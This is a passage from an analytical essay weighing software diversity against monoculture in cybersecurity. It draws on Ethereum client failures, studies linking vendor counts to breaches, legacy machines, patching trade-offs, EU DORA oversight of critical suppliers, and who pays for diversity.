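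Operators who run several clients also have more urgent updates to install. In 2026, for example, operators running both Besu and Lighthouse had an urgent update to install for each. Besu's developers released a security update on 27 July and withheld the details until 14 August (Faridi, 2026, *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*). Lighthouse's developers released a high-priority update on 9 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sigma Prime Flags Lighthouse Beacon-Node Security Patch as High Priority*).

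Changing software can also cause mistakes. Around the time of the 2023 failure, three validators lost part of their deposits. Offchain Labs thinks their operator probably made a mistake while switching clients or starting a backup. Instructions can also be confusing. In December 2025, Prysm's own team at first misunderstood whether the setting that fixed the fault turned a feature on or off.

Some operators accept this work. LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production* quotes one company, RockLogic, that runs five execution clients and six consensus clients. LambdaClass makes one of the five execution clients, so it has an interest in publicising the example. Running validators is also RockLogic's business, whereas an accounting office that ran five file-server programs would spend time on something its customers never see.

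### Vendors and breaches

The simplest figures for ordinary companies come from firms that sell single-vendor alternatives to variety. ITPro's *Multiple data protection vendors put business information at risk, says Dell* reports that 39% of organisations with several data-protection vendors had a cyber incident in 2019, compared with 20% of those with one. Dell sells data protection, and the number of vendors may not explain the difference. Large organisations tend to have both more vendors and more incidents, and some may have added a vendor because of an incident.

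Current Analysis' *New IBM Research Puts a Fine Point on How Complexity Impedes Effective* (2025) describes a survey of 1,000 executives by IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The average enterprise had 83 security products from 29 vendors, and more than half of the executives called this complicated infrastructure the biggest barrier to a good defence. Security staff find it hard to combine data from so many sources, and AI defenders have the same difficulty when log formats change. But most of those products presumably do different jobs, like a firewall and a password manager, so buying them from different vendors makes a company more complicated without giving it a fallback if one fails.

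Academic studies use better data, but isolating the cause is difficult in them too. In *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, Chu and Cavusoglu followed 1,783 American public companies between 2007 and 2017 and measured how far each relied on a few vendors for its accounting, personnel, customer and supply-chain software. They expected fewer vendors to make patching easier, because vendors release fixes on different schedules, but they did not measure patching delays. SAP, for instance, publishes security fixes monthly, and Oracle published its main ones four times a year.

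A direct comparison found no significant link between a company's number of vendors and its total breaches, although companies with fewer vendors had fewer breaches caused by insiders. The researchers then tried to remove the influence of unmeasured differences between companies by predicting each company's vendor choices from the vendor concentration of other companies in its industry, and relating those predictions to breaches. In this analysis, fewer vendors were associated with significantly fewer breaches of every kind.

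The size of that effect is doubtful. The prediction was weak, with a test statistic of 6.22, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a company whose vendor concentration was one standard deviation higher would have about 99% fewer breaches, which is hard to believe. The method also assumes that other companies' vendors affect a company's breaches only through its own choice of vendors. Geer argues that this assumption is false, because when an industry uses the same software, every company in it becomes a more attractive target.

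Two newer studies had different results. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, compared 456 American corporations and found that breaches were more likely at those with more varied applications, especially if they also had many machines. Breaches were less likely where IT staff were more concentrated, which fits Schneier's point about scarce expertise. Zarfsazi and Parekh (2026), in *When complexity Becomes Exposure*, covered 2020 to 2022 and measured complexity separately from variety. They found that complex software was associated with more breaches and varied hardware with fewer, but the link between complex software and breaches was stronger where hardware was more varied.

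These results make it plausible that variety is a burden for a company that already has trouble managing its systems, but they do not settle whether variety causes the breaches. They also measure only part of what diversity is meant to do. An additional system raises the chance of at least one breach even when diversity works as intended, and counting breaches at separate companies does not measure whether diversity keeps those companies from all failing on the same day.

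### Forgotten machines

Much of the software variety in a company is accidental. A merger leaves behind a second payroll system, or a server runs software that nobody has updated since its administrator left. An outdated machine can hinder an agent because its commands may be obsolete, its output may be odd, and a current exploit may crash it instead of compromising it, as WannaCry's did on Windows XP.

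An old, unmaintained machine hinders an agent only temporarily. Nobody patches it, so every published flaw stays open, and the agent can read about those flaws and try again. Nobody monitors it either, so failed attempts go undetected. Once inside, the agent may find old passwords that still work elsewhere. At the university where ARTEMIS ran, outdated encryption kept human testers out of an old server but did not stop the agent.

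Variety is maintained when somebody knows that the second system exists, patches and monitors it, and can move work onto it if the first one fails. Most accidental variety meets none of these conditions. Chu and Cavusoglu cite research in which companies that modernised their systems, or moved old ones to cloud services, had fewer security incidents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has ordered federal agencies to replace devices at the edges of their networks that manufacturers no longer support. The order may make those networks more alike, but it removes flaws that would otherwise never be fixed.

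### Other uses of the money

The most obvious alternative to paying for a second product is to spend the money on faster patching. To compare the two using invented numbers, suppose one serious flaw becomes public in each product every year, and the products share no flaws. Each day until the company patches a flaw, there is a 2% chance that an attacker uses it to take over every machine running that product. A company with two products runs each on half of its machines.

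| Choice | Average share of machines lost | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| One product, patched after 30 days | 45% | 45% |
| Two products, patched after 30 days | 45% | 21% |
| Two products, patched after 40 days | 55% | 31% |
| One product, patched after 3 days | 6% | 6% |

The third row assumes that staff work more slowly when they have two products to look after. The second product still makes total loss less likely, but the average loss goes up. Fast patching does better than diversity on both measures.

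The example covers only flaws the vendor has already fixed. A second product has an advantage over most other defences against unknown flaws and faulty updates.

| Defence | Main benefit | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Removes known flaws | Unknown flaws and faulty updates |
| Separated networks | Limits where an intruder can go from one machine | Machines in the same segment |
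| Fewer permissions | Limits what a stolen login can open | Flaws that need no login |
| Staged updates | Confines a faulty update to a few machines | Known flaws on machines that wait |
| Artificial diversity | Varies copies of a program with little staff training | Mistakes in the program's logic, and layouts that leak |
| Second product | Keeps some machines running when the other product fails | Shared passwords and components |

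No trial seems to have compared these options at equal budgets. The case for fewer permissions and separated networks is strongest where stolen credentials matter most, as they did at Hugging Face. Chu and Cavusoglu also counted eight kinds of security technology, including firewalls and access management. Adopting one more of them throughout a company was associated with about a quarter fewer breaches, though they acknowledge that four earlier studies found no such link for security investment.

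An organization that runs a single product can cheaply add staged updates and artificial diversity. A small office is probably better served by a well-patched monoculture with narrow permissions than by two neglected products. A hospital's appointment system is a stronger candidate for a second product, because patients cannot wait while somebody repairs the first.

### Rules on dependence

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating dependence on a few suppliers as a public risk. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since 17 January 2025, as Risk Ledger's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2026) explains. On 18 November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and placed them under direct oversight. Morgan Lewis'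 *DORA* (2025) lists the criteria, which include the damage a supplier's failure could do and how heavily financial companies rely on it.

Designation does not require banks to use more suppliers. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), from the Spanish market regulator CNMV, describes the aim as sound risk management by the suppliers themselves. CeFPro's *EU names critical tech providers as DORA oversight tightens* (2025) adds that the suppliers must pay annual fees for the oversight, and that supervisors could make banks suspend the services of a supplier that did not comply. DORA tries to make a dominant supplier less likely to fail, while Geer and his colleagues, in their 2003 report, wanted to limit how many machines would fail if one did.

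Half of all critical outsourcing spending goes to 30 suppliers, a proportion that has been stable for years, according to European Central Bank data cited in *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*, a page by Mitratech, which sells compliance software. The page also mentions a European Commission package of June 2026 that aims to reduce reliance on cloud, chip and software suppliers from outside the EU. Reducing that reliance would not necessarily reduce concentration. If every bank moved from one American cloud company to one European company, political dependence would fall, but a single flaw could still affect them all.

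The American proposals are at an earlier stage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wants the White House's cyber director to have agencies find out where monocultures exist in the federal government, and Congress to investigate the risk. Neither proposal would limit any supplier's share.

### Who benefits and who pays

A company that chooses unusual software bears the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose one of the hundred accounting offices could switch to a rare file server for an extra $3,000 a year. A worm would then have one fewer machine to spread from, which lowers the expected loss of each of the hundred offices by $50. The switch is worth $5,000 to the group but only $50 to the office that pays for it, so no office will switch on its own. If agents can break into the rare server too, the office gets less protection for the same $3,000, and so does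 the group.

Companies also have reasons to copy each other. Chu and Cavusoglu found that a company tended to use fewer vendors if its industry did. They suggest that popular vendors seem to know the industry better, and that shared software makes it easier to work with business partners.

Ethereum tries to correct the incentive with penalties that grow when many validators fail together. If validators with two thirds of the network vote for an invalid ledger, each can lose its whole deposit of 32 ether, so running the dominant client is riskier for the individual as well as for the network. Even so, 84% of validators ran Geth in January 2024. Coinbase, a large operator that used Geth, said that many others had also chosen it, according to Blockworks. It also said that the alternatives had improved and that it hoped to adopt one.

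Nethermind's failure did more to diversify clients than the penalties had. Within a week, 6% of operators had changed their execution client, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. Users had realised what would happen if Geth failed in the same way, and by October 2025 Geth's share had fallen to 41%.

The Prysm fault may have had the opposite effect. Offchain Labs warned eight days later that Lighthouse might have risen above 56% of the network as a result. Lido, which pools deposits from many people, put Lighthouse at 51% at the end of the year, and Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* found about 45% in its own data. Lighthouse had also been growing before the fault, so the fault's share of the increase is unknown. Each operator has good reason to leave a faulty client for the most trusted one, but if enough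 of them do, the network ends up with a more dangerous monoculture than before.

Somebody with a stake in the whole system therefore usually has to pay for diversity. RIPE NCC helped to develop NSD, and Sigma Prime, which makes Lighthouse, has received grants from the Ethereum Foundation. Lido spreads its validators across clients more evenly than the network as a whole, and has reason to, since a shared fault could hit a large part of its deposits at once. A mass failure would likewise bring insurers claims from many customers on one day, so they could offer lower premiums to companies that maintain a real alternative. Governments could pay through their own purchases, for example by keeping a second supplier in business even when the first is cheaper.
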